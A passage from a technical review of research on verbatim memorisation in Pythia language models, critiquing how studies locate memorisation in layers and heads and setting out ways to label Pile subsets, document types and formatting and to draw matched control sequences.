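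These scores also depend on the non-memorised class. Dentan and colleagues balanced the number of sequences in each class but describe no matching by subset, document type or formatting, so their non-memorised sequences were probably close to a random sample of the Pile, with far less code than the memorised set.

The researchers point out that line breaks appear in attention maps as vertical bars, because later tokens attend strongly to them. A 64-token passage of code usually has several line breaks, while running prose has few or none, so a classifier could do well at separating memorised from non-memorised sequences by counting bars. The study did not include a surface-only classifier given the same sequences, which would have shown how much of the 89% came from formatting.

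The 75.6% score for the scheme with a code class is some evidence against this explanation, because we might expect networks that mainly detect code to do best when code has its own class. But an unmatched non-memorised class would also contain some code, which the networks would have to distinguish from memorised code. Confusion between the two may explain the lower score, though we can't tell from the minimum F1 alone which class was hardest.

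Dentan and colleagues then traced which parts of the maps the networks relied on. For the 12B model, Guess was associated with lower layers, most strongly layer 6, and with diagonal lines that mark repeated text. Recall was associated with the highest layers and with attention between neighbouring tokens, and non-memorised text with the middle layers. They concluded that the upper layers matter greatly for recalling text and less for the model's general abilities.

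The contrast between Guess and Recall does not depend on the controls, because both classes consist of memorised text. It can still reflect domain, since numbered lists and repetitive code fall mainly into one class and licences and scripture into the other. The contrast with non-memorised text is less secure, because middle-layer attention could be typical of running prose, and upper-layer attention typical of licences and page templates, whether or not the model has memorised them.

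The method also shows only where the classes look different, not which parts of the model are needed to reproduce a passage. Dentan and colleagues acknowledge this and did not disable any part of the model themselves. They cite an experiment by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced word-for-word reproduction while preserving performance. That result supports a role for the upper layers, but it does not show that unmemorised text of the same type would have been unaffected.

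### Important heads within and between domains

Chen and colleagues compared memorised sequences from different sources with each other. They replaced the output of one attention head with the average of the other heads in its layer, let the model generate the continuation again and counted how many tokens changed. The more tokens changed, the more important the head. (The formula printed in the paper counts the tokens that stayed the same, but the results they describe are for tokens that changed.)

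They repeated this for every head and compared the most important 20% of heads across sequences and domains. A domain here is one source of a model's training text, which for Pythia means a Pile subset. They measured the overlap between lists of heads with Jaccard similarity. Two random lists would share 4% of all heads and cover 36% between them, so the overlap expected by chance is 4/36, or about 11%.

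| Model | Two sequences, same domain | Two domains | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 58.0% | 46.2% | 11.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 69.8% | 17.0% | 11.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66.0% | 19.7% | 11.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 67.6% | 15.0% | 11.1% |
| StarCoder 7B | 96.8% | 13.6% | 11.1% |

In the 12B model, 67.6% means two memorised sequences from the same subset share roughly 81% of their important heads. Two subsets share about 26%, not far above the 20% expected by chance. If a single set of heads handled memorisation in general, the overlap between subsets should be much higher. A researcher who compared memorised GitHub text with prose controls in this model could easily mistake heads that matter for GitHub text for memorisation heads.

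In the 1B model, by contrast, the important heads are nearly as similar between subsets as within them, so a mismatch between code and prose may have less effect on which heads stand out. Chen and colleagues describe overlap between domains as falling with model size, but in Pythia almost all of the fall occurs between 1B and 2.8B. The number of heads also rises there, from 128 to 1,024, so each head in the 1B model probably has to process many kinds of text.

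Chen and colleagues also looked for heads that are important in every domain, which they think may relate to memorisation itself. They found two among the 1B model's 128 heads. They found none among the 12B model's 1,440, although two were important in over 90% of domains. They ran the experiment only on memorised sequences, so they cannot tell whether such heads serve memorisation or are needed for any text, and heads that matter in every domain may well be needed for any text.

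The finding that important heads in Pythia are concentrated in the earlier layers has the same limitation. Damage to an early layer passes through every later one, so it could change the output for unmemorised text just as much.

The sample sizes are another problem. The researchers report using 10,000 memorised sequences per domain for models up to 7B and 2,500 for larger ones. By their own counts, GitHub is the only subset from which the 12B model reproduced at least 2,500. It reproduced six or fewer from seven other subsets, including two from EuroParl and one each from three others. A ranking of 1,440 heads based on one or two sequences would be very noisy, which would lower the overlap between subsets.

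They also report an overlap of around 30% between EuroParl and DM Mathematics in the 12B model, although their counts include no memorised sequences from DM Mathematics. The head experiment may have used a different sample or a looser definition of memorisation. The 15.0% for Pythia 12B is therefore uncertain.

Small samples cannot explain the whole pattern, because StarCoder shows it too. The 7B version reproduced at least 852 sequences from each of its 21 code collections, yet the heads that mattered for memorisation overlapped by only 13.6% between collections. These collections are mostly programming languages, so memorised Java apparently depends on quite different heads from memorised Scala. "Code" may be too broad a category for matching in this kind of experiment.

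Repetition may also explain part of the high overlap within a domain. Memorised GitHub text includes many copies and near-copies of the same templates, and two versions of one template would naturally depend on the same heads. The paper does not describe removing near-copies before comparing sequences.

### Lower layers after filtering out code

Eichin and colleagues tried to remove the problem at the start. They sampled 64-token sequences from the lists for six deduplicated Pythia models and rejected any text with:

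- excessive capitalisation
- certain characters typical of code
- more than five digits
- repeated substrings.

The controls had to pass the same filter, which should remove most program code, numbered lists, legal citations full of section numbers, and licence clauses in capitals. A newsletter sign-up form, a verse of scripture or a licence paragraph in ordinary sentences could still pass.

The four groups of 32 sequences for each model were recited text, recollected text, ordinary controls and duplicated controls. Both sets of controls came from the end of the training data, and according to the researchers, only the last checkpoint had trained on that text. Memorised sequences are spread throughout training, so at most checkpoints the model had already trained on some of them but on none of the controls, unless copies of the controls occurred earlier.

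The main text defines the duplicated controls as having more than five copies, like the recited sequences, but the appendix defines them as having five or fewer, like the other controls. The appendix definition is probably a misprint, since otherwise the two control groups would be the same. But the two groups had almost identical average results on the main measure, as we would expect if the same rule had selected both.

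The difference affects one of the paper's main conclusions. Eichin and colleagues found that training on other text tended to undo the learning of recited sequences, but not of recollected ones or controls. They infer that recited text needs many copies to stay learned. If the duplicated controls have more than five copies, repetition alone does not make a sequence vulnerable to this loss. If they have fewer, no control matches the recited group's repetition, and the effect could come from repetition, memorisation or the type of text that people copy.

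### What they measured

The researchers simulated a training step at each saved checkpoint, with the sampled sequences added to the batch. They then calculated how much each part of the update would change the loss on a given sequence:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment).

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on that sequence responds to parameter changes. Update size is how far that part of the update moves the parameters. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would lower the loss, so it is negative when the update makes the prediction worse. The changes can be added up over layers, so the researchers could see where in the model a sequence was being learned.

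Memorised sequences aligned more closely with their own updates than the controls did. They were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers throughout training, and their alignment was also highest there. The contrast with the controls was clearest in the MLP layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. In these layers, the controls had about half the alignment of the memorised sequences.

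They also tested whether these measurements could predict memorisation. For the 1B model, they trained a linear classifier on five features from the decomposition, the model's loss on the sequence, or both, and tested it on 128 sequences held out from the classifier's training. At step 10,000 of 143,000, its accuracy was 84.4% with the loss alone, 75.0% with the decomposition and 90.6% with both. The highest accuracy was 96.1%, at step 40,000. For the 6.9B model at step 10,000, adding the decomposition to the loss raised accuracy from 77.3% to 88.3%.

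With 128 sequences, the gain is eight more correct answers for the 1B model and 14 for the 6.9B model. The improvement is probably real, at least for the larger model, but its size is uncertain. The study does not compare these results with a surface-only classifier.

Some evidence suggests that such a classifier would have done better than chance. The researchers' classifiers were 67 to 69% accurate up to step 256, less than 0.2% of the way through training. The model could have seen highly duplicated passages several times by then, so this result alone does not prove that the texts differed.

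The recollected sequences are more informative. Their average loss had separated from that of the controls by step 1,000, when the model had completed 0.7% of training. These models make one and a half passes over the data, so a sequence with five copies occurs about seven times in training, and only about one such sequence in 20 would have appeared even once by step 1,000. The early gap therefore cannot come mainly from memorising those exact passages. Either the recollected texts were easier to predict, or the model had learned from slightly different versions of them. Either way, the filter left a difference between the groups that existed before the model had memorised most of the recollected text.

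### Disabling parameters and heads

To test cause and effect, Eichin and colleagues set to zero the parameters that had contributed most to learning the memorised sequences. After they zeroed 0.02% of the parameters, leaving out the embeddings (which convert tokens into numbers), the 1B model reproduced almost none of its 64 memorised sequences. Using information from later in training, they needed to zero only 0.002%. The smaller interventions raised the loss on the controls by less than 0.1.

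This is the best evidence in the four studies that a small part of a model can affect memorised text more than other text, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers chose the parameters using the same 64 sequences on which they tested the effect, so the parameters may be specific to those passages. The controls had also passed the filter that excluded code, so they could not reveal damage to the model's handling of code.

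Most of the selected parameters were in attention layers, so the researchers also disabled heads one at a time in the three attention layers that seemed most involved. With head 0 in the first layer (layer 0) disabled, the 1B model could reproduce only five of the 32 recited sequences and one of the 32 recollected ones. They report that disabling a single head was enough to have this kind of effect in models up to 1B, but they found no such head in models from 1.4B upwards. The number of heads cannot fully explain this difference, because the 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and heads.

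Disabling that head raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25. Eichin and colleagues describe this as leaving large parts of the model intact, but it is a substantial change for a test that requires 32 correct tokens. If the loss on memorised text rose by the same amount per token, the probability of the full continuation would fall by a factor of e^(0.25 × 32), or about 3,000. Greedy decoding might still succeed, because the most probable token can stay the same when its probability drops. But general damage could account for some of the lost sequences, and this head is useful for text the model has not memorised.

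Training the model on one recited sequence also tended to improve its predictions of the others, and until about step 20,000 this effect came largely from attention in the lower layers. The researchers infer that the model uses a shared mechanism for memorised text. But sign-up forms, legal notices and similar passages might produce the same effect simply because they are alike. Duplicated controls from the same document types would distinguish the two explanations.

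### How much of the lower-layer result is due to code?

Code probably exaggerated the effect in GPT-Neo without creating all of it. Eichin and colleagues also found that the lower layers were most involved, using a different family of models, a different measure and text with code removed. If regular syntax were the only reason for the GPT-Neo result, we would not expect the same pattern in filtered text.

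Eichin and colleagues' result is also hard to reconcile with the account of Dentan and colleagues, who associate the lower layers with predictable text and the upper layers with recall. The filter removed repeated substrings as well as code, so it should have excluded many of the sequences that Dentan and colleagues would class as guesses, yet the lower layers remained important. Both studies may be right, because they measured different things. Dentan and colleagues examined only attention patterns, while the alignment that Eichin and colleagues measured was strongest in the MLP layers. A model could store a passage's distinctive wording in its lower layers and use attention near the output to fill in the words between.

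The filtered study covers only 64 memorised sequences per model. Filtering by characters does not match the groups by subset, so the memorised group could still consist largely of notices and scripture while the controls are articles and web pages. The result also applies only to the minority of the list that is not code. GitHub supplies about two thirds or more of what Pythia memorises, and the lower layers could play a larger or smaller part for those sequences.

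The evidence for special memorisation heads is weaker than the evidence about layers. Head 2 in GPT-Neo attends to rare tokens in any text, and disabling head 0 in Pythia 1B also harms predictions of unmemorised text. In the larger Pythia models, Eichin and colleagues found no single head with a comparable effect, and Chen and colleagues found that important heads varied greatly between domains.

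The data from Stoehr and colleagues would allow a more direct test. If 54% is the share of code among their memorised passages, about 239 are code and 203 are not, which is enough to calculate gradients for each type separately and compare them with controls of the same type. If a lower-layer pattern appeared in both comparisons, the balance of code and other text could not explain it. If it appeared only for code, Dentan and colleagues would have a much stronger case that it reflects syntax.

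## How can the subset, document type and formatting of a sequence be established?

Pythia's published training files contain tokens but no source labels. To find a sequence's Pile subset, researchers have to trace it to its original document or search for its text in a labelled copy of the Pile. They have to judge its document type from the wording, by hand or with a classifier. Formatting is the easiest to establish, because a short program can count line breaks, digits and similar features.

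### Why three labels?

A sequence's subset, document type and formatting labels often conflict. A licence at the top of a GitHub file comes from a code source, but it is worded as English prose and laid out as a comment block. A researcher might compare it with a Python function if they recorded only its subset, or with a court opinion if they recorded only its wording.

The table labels three snippets of memorised text. Ghosh and colleagues print the first two, and Prashanth and colleagues print the third. The symbol ⏎ marks a line break.

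| Snippet | Pile subset | Document type | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| `subject to the terms of the Mozilla⏎// Public License v.` | Probably GitHub | Licence | Comment block |
| `'2014-07-22', '2014-07-23'` | Unclear | List | One line of digits and punctuation |
| `(b) The wishes of the child, as expressed directly by the child` | Probably FreeLaw | Legal opinion | Lettered item in running prose |

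The subsets here are guesses. The dates could come from a program, a Stack Exchange question or a web page, and only a lookup would show which.

The subset is also a poor substitute for the document type. Chen and colleagues classified whole subsets, so they counted patents as structural text along with code, and they acknowledge that Pile-CC may contain documents of various types. Gao and colleagues report that Stack Exchange covers subjects from programming to gardening and Buddhism. The ArXiv subset consists of papers in LaTeX, where typesetting commands interrupt the English.

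### Tracing a sequence to its document

Neither version of Pythia's pre-shuffled training data includes subset labels. The Hugging Face user pietrolesci provides a copy of the deduplicated version with three columns: a sequence number, a batch number and the sequence's 2,049 tokens. EleutherAI's *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled*, the standard version, consists of 21 token files and an index, with no metadata file.

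The original Pile did have labels. According to the documentation of Oumi, a software platform for training models, each record holds a text and a field called `pile_set_name`. The task is therefore to trace a training sequence back to one of these records.

1. Find the sequence in the training data. Each file in pietrolesci's copy holds 1,000 batches of 1,024 sequences. If numbering starts at zero, sequence 5,000,000 is number 832 in batch 4,882, which is in the fifth file.
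2. Find its source document. The training software used three maps to shuffle and cut the text. The shuffle map converts the position in training to a sample number, the sample map gives the document and token at which that sample starts, and the document map gives that document's number in the unshuffled files.
3. Read the whole document from the unshuffled files.
4. Convert the labelled Pile records to tokens with Pythia's tokeniser, and look for a record with exactly the same tokens. Its `pile_set_name` is the subset.

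The deduplication method removed whole documents, so any document that survived should still match its record.

Pietrolesci's copy includes the maps for the deduplicated version. The maps in *pile preshuffled seeds* are for ten other shuffles, so they would lead to the wrong documents. The unshuffled files come in 83 parts, and EleutherAI warns that joining them takes over a day, though no more than 5 GB of memory.

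The maps are also the best way to find where one document ends and the next begins. Ecosyste.ms' *EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests* lists a report that the deduplicated pre-shuffled files have no end-of-document tokens. It also lists a proposed correction to the documentation on how the data is indexed. Before tracing thousands of sequences, researchers should check that a few contain the expected text.

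A study that doesn't need the released list can avoid this work by starting from labelled documents. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) sampled 4,000 Pile documents and scored how well a model reproduced each one. Of the 30 it selected as memorised, 28 came from GitHub and two from PubMed Central. The model predicted 98% of their continuation tokens correctly on average, so some might fail the stricter 32-token test.

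### Searching for the text

Researchers can instead search for the passage with infini-gram, a search engine for training text that has an index of the 211 million documents in the Pile's training set. According to infini-gram's *Python Package* documentation, the index is 2.5 TiB and the transfer fee is about $0.09 per GB, so downloading it would cost roughly $250.

This index may not show which subset a document comes from. The Python package returns a metadata field with each document, but the field is empty in the documentation's example, which uses the Pile's validation set. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the guide to the online service, does not list metadata among the output fields. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), by the engine's developer, explains that the engine can link documents to their metadata, so the metadata is probably missing because of how the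 team built these indexes.

Building a new index would solve the problem. According to infini-gram's *Indexing Custom Datasets*, the option `--add_metadata` keeps every field except the text, which would include `pile_set_name`. The example command for the Pile is set for 64 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. At 7 bytes per token, an index of the full 383 billion tokens would take about 2.7 TB, plus 2.3 TB of temporary space if split into two parts. A new index is worthwhile only for a study that needs to label a large share of the list.

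A search can also miss text because the ready-made index uses Llama 2's tokeniser rather than Pythia's, and finds only matches that start and end at token boundaries. A 64-token window often begins or ends inside a word, so it is safer to drop the first and last words before searching. Chen and colleagues found that some 64-token sequences from OLMo 2 shrank to 46 tokens under the Llama 2 tokeniser, and they describe their frequency counts as approximate. A new index could use Pythia's own tokeniser, since its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is below infini-gram's limit of 65,535.

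### Passages that occur in several subsets

The same licence can appear in GitHub files, on web pages and in Stack Exchange answers, so a text search, which returns every document containing the passage, may give several possible sources. Tracing a training sequence gives only one, because each sequence was cut from a particular place in the data.

The rest of the training sequence can often help narrow down the subset, document type and formatting. For example, the text just after a licence header usually belongs to one program, so searching for it should identify the file. The text searched for must come from the same document as the header, since a training sequence can contain parts of several documents.

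If the passage still matches several subsets, researchers should record each subset and its share of the matching documents. For example, a paragraph found in 900 GitHub documents, 80 Pile-CC documents and 20 Stack Exchange documents is better labelled "GitHub, 90%" than "GitHub". A study can then exclude passages whose largest share is below a chosen threshold. The shares are useful even when tracing has identified the source, because the model may have learned the paragraph from any of the 1,000 documents.

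These counts should include each document only once. The mean document size that Gao and colleagues report implies that the Pile has about 146 million documents before repetition, but infini-gram's index has 211 million. The index therefore seems to include the repeated copies of some subsets, so two hits in PubMed Central may be the same article.

If a document boundary falls inside the 64 tokens, the prompt and continuation may come from different subsets. The simplest solution is to exclude these windows and report how many came from each subset, because this will remove more windows from GitHub than from subsets with longer documents.

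### Which parts of the Pile are still available?

The token files for both versions of Pythia are on Hugging Face and cover all 22 subsets, so researchers can still read the text of any training sequence. The labelled records are harder to obtain. The official dataset page, EleutherAI's *pile*, has only a description and a loading script. Oumi warns that the script does not work with version 4.0 or later of the Hugging Face software that runs it.

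The main substitute is a copy called *pile-uncopyrighted*, which NVIDIA uses as the download source in its instructions for training on the Pile. It leaves out the five subsets that raise copyright problems, which made up 25% of the Pile's bytes, so labels remain available for the other 17 subsets.

Researchers can partly label the missing quarter by elimination. A document that matches no record in the 17 remaining subsets probably comes from one of the other five, if matching is reliable for those 17. Its length can then help narrow down which one. Documents average 538 KiB in Books3, 370 KiB in BookCorpus2, 30 KiB in OpenSubtitles, 23 KiB in YouTube Subtitles and 4 KiB in OpenWebText2. Length should therefore separate most books from web pages, but it can't reliably distinguish the two book collections or the two subtitle collections from each other.

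### The classifier for code and natural language

Prashanth and colleagues used a text classifier to sort sequences into code and natural language. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on random samples from BookCorpus, which contains books by unpublished authors, and github-code, which contains source files. Training took 1,000 steps with 256 passages in each. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.995 on held-out passages.

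The classifier gives each sequence a score, and higher scores indicate natural language. The researchers labelled 500 random sequences by hand and used them to look for cut-offs that made almost every classification correct. They counted a sequence as code if it scored 0.4 or less and as natural language if it scored 0.525 or more, and left out everything in between.

The F1 score shows that the classifier can distinguish books from source files, which is an easy task. The reported learning rate of 10⁻⁷ is hundreds of times lower than usual for this kind of model. Either the two collections were so different that the model needed very little adjustment, or the reported rate is a misprint.

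The 500 sequences are a more relevant test, but a small one. Perhaps a tenth of the Pile is code, so a random sample of 500 sequences would include only about 50 code sequences. Even if the classifier labelled all 50 correctly, its true error rate on code could be as high as 6%.

Classification errors also matter more in the memorised set, because it contains so much more code. Suppose the classifier mistakes 2% of code for natural language and makes no other errors. Code would then make up only 0.2% of the sequences labelled as natural language in a sample that is 10% code, but 4.5% in a sample that is 70% code. A cut-off that works almost perfectly on random Pile text may therefore leave a noticeable amount of code among the memorised sequences labelled as natural language.

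The classifier has more basic limits for choosing controls:

- **It leaves out uncertain cases.** These probably include many comment blocks and other mixed texts, for which suitable controls are especially hard to find.
- **It has only two categories.** Neither training collection represents court opinions, tables or licences, so the "natural language" label, which also covers chapter indexes, does not mean running prose.
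- **It ignores most of the layout.** DistilBERT's tokeniser treats line breaks and indentation as ordinary spaces. A column of names and the same names in a sentence look almost identical to it.

### A finer set of document types

Ten document types would cover most of the memorised text described so far. Researchers would need to test the string cues suggested below before relying on them. They should apply the cues from top to bottom and stop at the first match, so that a licence inside a source file counts as a licence.

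| Document type | Examples | Possible cue |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or notice | Software licences, copyright lines, terms of use | Eight consecutive words from a standard licence |
| Markup or page template | HTML, CSS, generated documentation | Several tags or style rules |
| Configuration or data | Settings, project files, checksums | Pairs of names and values, long hexadecimal strings |
| Program code | Functions, declarations, imports | Keywords such as `return` with brackets or semicolons |
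| Legal text | Court opinions, statutes | "F.2d", "§", citations with a year |
| Scripture or liturgy | Bible verses, prayers | Verse numbers, names of translations |
| List or table | Indexes, dates, numbered entries | A repeating or incrementing template |
| Web boilerplate | Menus, sign-up forms, straplines | "Subscribe", "log in", "read more" |
| Running prose | Articles, stories, abstracts | Complete sentences and no earlier match |
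| Mixed or unclear | Everything else | None |

Licences need the most careful rule. A search for the word "license" would also find a Stack Exchange question about choosing one and a court case about a driver's license. A search for a licence's full name can miss actual licence text. In the first snippet, a line break and two slashes separate "Mozilla" from "Public License", so the exact phrase "Mozilla Public License" never occurs.

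A better rule first removes comment markers from the start of each line, then joins the lines, converts everything to lower case and reduces repeated spaces to one. It then checks whether any eight consecutive words occur in a collection of standard licence texts. This also works when the window contains only the middle of a licence, with no title or copyright line. A separate rule can catch short notices in which "copyright" appears next to a year.

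Researchers should then check a sample by hand. For each type, they could draw 50 sequences from the memorised set and 50 from the possible controls, and check them without knowing which set each came from. If 47 of 50 labels are correct, the estimated precision is 94%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84 to 98%. The two sets need separate estimates because a rule that finds nearly all the memorised licences but misses many unmemorised ones will make the sets appear to differ more than they do. Researchers should also label a random sample of all the text, because checking only the sequences a rule selected cannot reveal the ones it missed.

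Two people should label the same sequences independently. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If they agree on 90% of sequences and would agree on 30% by chance, kappa is 0.86. A much lower value would suggest that the types are too vague. A language model could replace the string rules, as in Leybzon's thesis on OLMo, but its labels would need the same checks, since the thesis's "promotional content" category is very broad.

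### Eight formatting features

These features describe a text of T tokens, which decode to C characters. A feature is zero if its formula would divide by zero.

| Feature | Formula |
|---|---|
| Line breaks | Number of line-break characters |
| Leading whitespace | Spaces and tabs directly after a line break / C |
| Digit share | Digits / C |
| Punctuation share | Characters other than letters, digits and whitespace / C |
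| Capital share | Capital letters / all letters |
| Markup tags | Number of strings such as `<li>` or `</code>` |
| Comment lines | Lines that begin with `//`, `#`, `*` or `--` / lines that begin inside the text |
| Repeated trigrams | 1 − (distinct runs of three tokens / (T − 2)) |

Three of the licence snippet's 56 characters (5%) are punctuation, and three of its 43 letters (7%) are capitals. The only line that begins inside it is a comment, so its comment-line value is 1. The legal snippet is also 5% punctuation but has no line breaks or comments. The dates are 62% digits and 35% punctuation. These features together easily separate the three snippets, though no single feature does.

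Internal repetition can be measured as the share of trigrams (runs of three tokens) that repeat an earlier one. A text of 32 tokens contains 30 trigrams. If it repeats the same four tokens throughout, only four trigrams are distinct, so the share is 1 − 4/30, or 0.87. Prashanth and colleagues instead used Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes, and measured the total length. That length depends only on how often each symbol occurs, so shuffling a text would not change it, while the trigram measure also reflects order.

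Some of the formulas make predictable mistakes. The pattern for markup tags also matches `List<String>` in Java, and a line that begins with `#` may be a heading. A window can cut a tag in half or start partway through a line's indentation. Gao and colleagues extracted Pile-CC's text from the original web pages, so a website menu there may have almost no tags, and only its document type would identify it as a menu.

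Researchers should record the measured values, not just whether a text passes a cut-off such as Eichin and colleagues' limit of five digits. A paragraph with six digits and a table with 60 are very different, but both fail that limit.

### Prompt and continuation

Each feature needs separate values for the 32-token prompt and the 32-token continuation. For example, a window might begin with the last sentence of a licence, with no line breaks, and continue with a list of short import statements, with eight. A function with four line breaks in each half has the same total, but the model's task is different.

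The model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt can reflect only the prompt's formatting, while its activity during the continuation can reflect the formatting of both halves. Prashanth and colleagues calculated many of their features separately for the prompt, the continuation and all 64 tokens.

A ninth measure is the share of the continuation's trigrams that also occur in the prompt. It can show whether the continuation copies the prompt, which separate values for the two don't show. The share will be high for repeated placeholder text and usually low for a paragraph of a licence.

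For controls, the continuation's features should come from the training text. The model's output differs from that text by definition and may have different formatting. If a study records the model's activity while it generates freely, it should measure the output as well, because those are the tokens the model processed.

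## How are matched controls drawn and checked?

Researchers draw matched controls by pairing each memorised sequence with an unmemorised one from the same Pile subset and of the same document type, choosing the one with the most similar formatting. They then check that the two groups no longer differ by domain. Statisticians have used this method, called matching, since the 1940s, mostly to compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. For Pythia, memorisation takes the place of the treatment, and the outcome is whatever researchers measure inside the model.

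Rosenbaum and Rubin (1985) worked through a similar problem in *Constructing a Control Group Using Multivariate Matched Sampling Methods*. They had records of 221 children exposed to barbiturates before birth and 7,027 unexposed children. They decided against drawing controls at random because many unexposed children were quite unlike any exposed child. Requiring agreement on categories of all 20 background variables would have left 95 exposed children without a match. They required an exact match only on sex and took the closest available child on a summary of the other variables. Matching reduced the difference in the mothers' average age from 59% of a standard deviation to 8%.

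The same compromise suits the Pile. Controls can often be matched exactly on subset and document type, because each has few values, but formatting needs an approximate match.

### The procedure

1. Rerun the 32-token test on the memorised sequences and drop any that the model no longer reproduces.
2. Put near-identical memorised sequences into groups and keep one sequence from each, so that one licence does not count a thousand times.
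3. Draw a large pool of other training sequences and keep those that the same model fails to reproduce. Remove near-copies of memorised sequences.
4. Sort both sets into cells. All the sequences in a cell have the same subset and document type.
5. Within each cell, pair each memorised sequence with the control whose formatting is nearest. Leave it unmatched if no control is close enough, and use each control only once.
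6. Check the pairs. If a check fails, change the matching rules and return to step 4.
7. If the study trains a probe, divide the pairs into a training set and a test set. Keep both members of a pair, and all the text related to either, on the same side.

The distance used to match formatting can also include duplicate count, token rarity and length. Duplicate counts should first be converted to logarithms, or a few very large values will dominate the distance. Using a distance allows a finer match than the single cut-off of five copies that Eichin and colleagues used.

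Exact matching on a few key variables, nearest-neighbour matching, limits on the distance between matches and measures of balance are established practice in statistics. Grouping near-copies, splitting by group and testing the pairs with a classifier that uses only surface features are adaptations to language-model data. The thresholds suggested below for these adaptations are untested starting points.

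Rubin (2001) separates the design of a study, which researchers can finish and evaluate before any outcome data exist, from its analysis. For Pythia, this means fixing the pairs of memorised and control sequences before recording the model's internal activity. Researchers who have seen the activity could keep adjusting the matching rules, perhaps without noticing, until they got the result they expected.

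Stuart (2010) writes in the review *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* that researchers may repeat the matching many times and keep the version with the best balance, as long as they don't use outcomes to choose it.

### Grouping near-copies

A thousand copies of one licence provide little more information than a single copy. If they made up half of the memorised set, half the weight in every average would come from one text, and the usual standard errors would be far too small.

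One way to find near-copies is to list every run of five consecutive tokens in each 64-token sequence, which gives 60 runs, and compare the lists using Jaccard similarity. If two headers differ only in the year, and the year is one token, at most five runs change. With five changed, the headers share 55 of 65 distinct runs, so their similarity is 0.85. If one window starts ten tokens later in the same licence, the two share 50 of 70 runs and their similarity is 0.71. A threshold of 0.5 would catch both cases, and any two windows of the same licence that start up to 20 tokens apart.

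If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go into one group, even if A and C have less in common. Long chains of such matches can group texts that are not alike, so someone should read samples from the largest groups. Keeping one sequence from each group also means that the result describes distinct memorised texts rather than entries on the released list.

Two different paragraphs of the Apache licence are not near-copies, so both can stay in the study. But all passages from the same standard text or source document belong on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise a probe could learn the licence's vocabulary from one paragraph and recognise it in the other.

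### The pool of controls

The procedure removes near-copies of memorised sequences from the controls. For example, a licence header with an unusual copyright holder can fail the 32-token test by a single token. Its formatting would match a memorised header almost perfectly, but it would make a poor control because the model has stored nearly all of it.

Keeping only the sequences that the model reproduces worst as controls would be the opposite mistake. The 30 memorised documents in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* were the ones Pythia 70M reproduced best. The controls were two blocks taken from the bottom of the same ranking, with the same mix of subsets. The model predicted only 35% of their continuation tokens correctly.

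At the best layer, a probe separated memorised documents from controls with 96.5% accuracy. It separated the two control blocks from each other with about 55% accuracy, which is chance level for the measure used. The paper attributes the gap to memorisation. However, both control blocks come from the bottom of the same ranking, so they should resemble each other. GitHub files at the top and bottom probably differ in document type and formatting, with more licences and templates at the top and more unusual code at the bottom. Matching by subset alone cannot rule out that the probe detected these differences rather than memorisation.

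Researchers should also avoid matching on the model's own perplexity. Stuart advises against matching on anything the treatment may have affected, and memorising a passage lowers its perplexity. Choosing controls with equally low perplexity would therefore remove part of the effect under study.

### Distance and caliper

Formatting features have different units, so each difference has to be divided by that feature's standard deviation. For p features, a simple distance between a memorised sequence m and a control c is

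distance = √[(1/p) × Σ ((mⱼ − cⱼ) / sⱼ)²],

where mⱼ and cⱼ are the values of feature j and sⱼ is its standard deviation among the possible controls in the cell.

Suppose a memorised code sequence has 6 line breaks, 10% digits and 25% punctuation, and the standard deviations are 3 line breaks, 8 percentage points and 10 percentage points.

| Candidate | Line breaks | Digits | Punctuation | Distance |
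|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 12% | 22% | 0.30 |
| B | 6 | 2% | 25% | 0.58 |

Candidate A is the better match, although B agrees exactly on two of the three features. Squaring the differences penalises one large mismatch more than several small ones.

The Mahalanobis distance, which statisticians often use instead, also allows for correlations between features. According to Stuart, it works well with fewer than eight variables and less well with many. Measuring the eight formatting features separately for the prompt and the continuation already gives 16 variables, and the overlap between the prompt and the continuation adds another.

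The usual solution is the propensity score, which Rosenbaum and Rubin defined in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (1983) as the probability of receiving the treatment given the observed variables. Here it is the probability that a sequence is memorised, given its domain. They proved that treated and untreated units with the same score have the same distribution of those variables. Matching on this one number can therefore balance 17 features on average, though the two members of a pair may still differ. Researchers have to estimate the score, usually by logistic regression.

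A good method combines the two measures by considering only controls with a similar propensity score, then taking the nearest of these on the few features that matter most. In the barbiturate study, Mahalanobis matching alone left a difference of 20% of a standard deviation in the propensity score. Adding a limit on the score difference reduced this to 3%, and no single variable then differed by more than 11%.

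Statisticians call such a limit a caliper and usually apply it to the score's log odds, ln(e / (1 − e)), where e is the score. According to Stuart, if the score's variance among treated units is double that among controls, a limit of 0.2 standard deviations removes 98% of the bias in a normally distributed variable. The SAS manual *The PSMATCH Procedure* gives a default of 0.25 but notes that 0.20 is optimal in many settings.

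For example, if the log odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations allows a difference of 0.3. A memorised sequence with a propensity score of 0.60 could then be paired with a control at 0.54 but not with one at 0.50. These limits apply to the propensity score. Formatting distance has no equivalent standard, so a study should report the limit it used and how many sequences that limit left unmatched.

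### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 memorised sequences remain after grouping, and the pool contains 50,000 sequences that the model fails to reproduce. For simplicity, we assume that all sequences of the same document type come from the same subset.

| Document type | Memorised | Pool | Matched pairs | Expected in 1,000 random controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 600 | 5,000 | 600 | 100 |
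| Licences | 150 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Lists | 150 | 1,000 | 150 | 20 |
| Prose | 100 | 43,950 | 100 | 879 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50,000 | 900 | 1,000 |

One-to-one matching gives 900 pairs and leaves 100 licences unmatched, because the pool has only one licence for every three memorised ones, even though it is 50 times the size of the memorised set. Stuart recommends nearest-neighbour matching without reusing controls when there are more than about three times as many controls as treated units. Code, lists and prose easily meet that condition.

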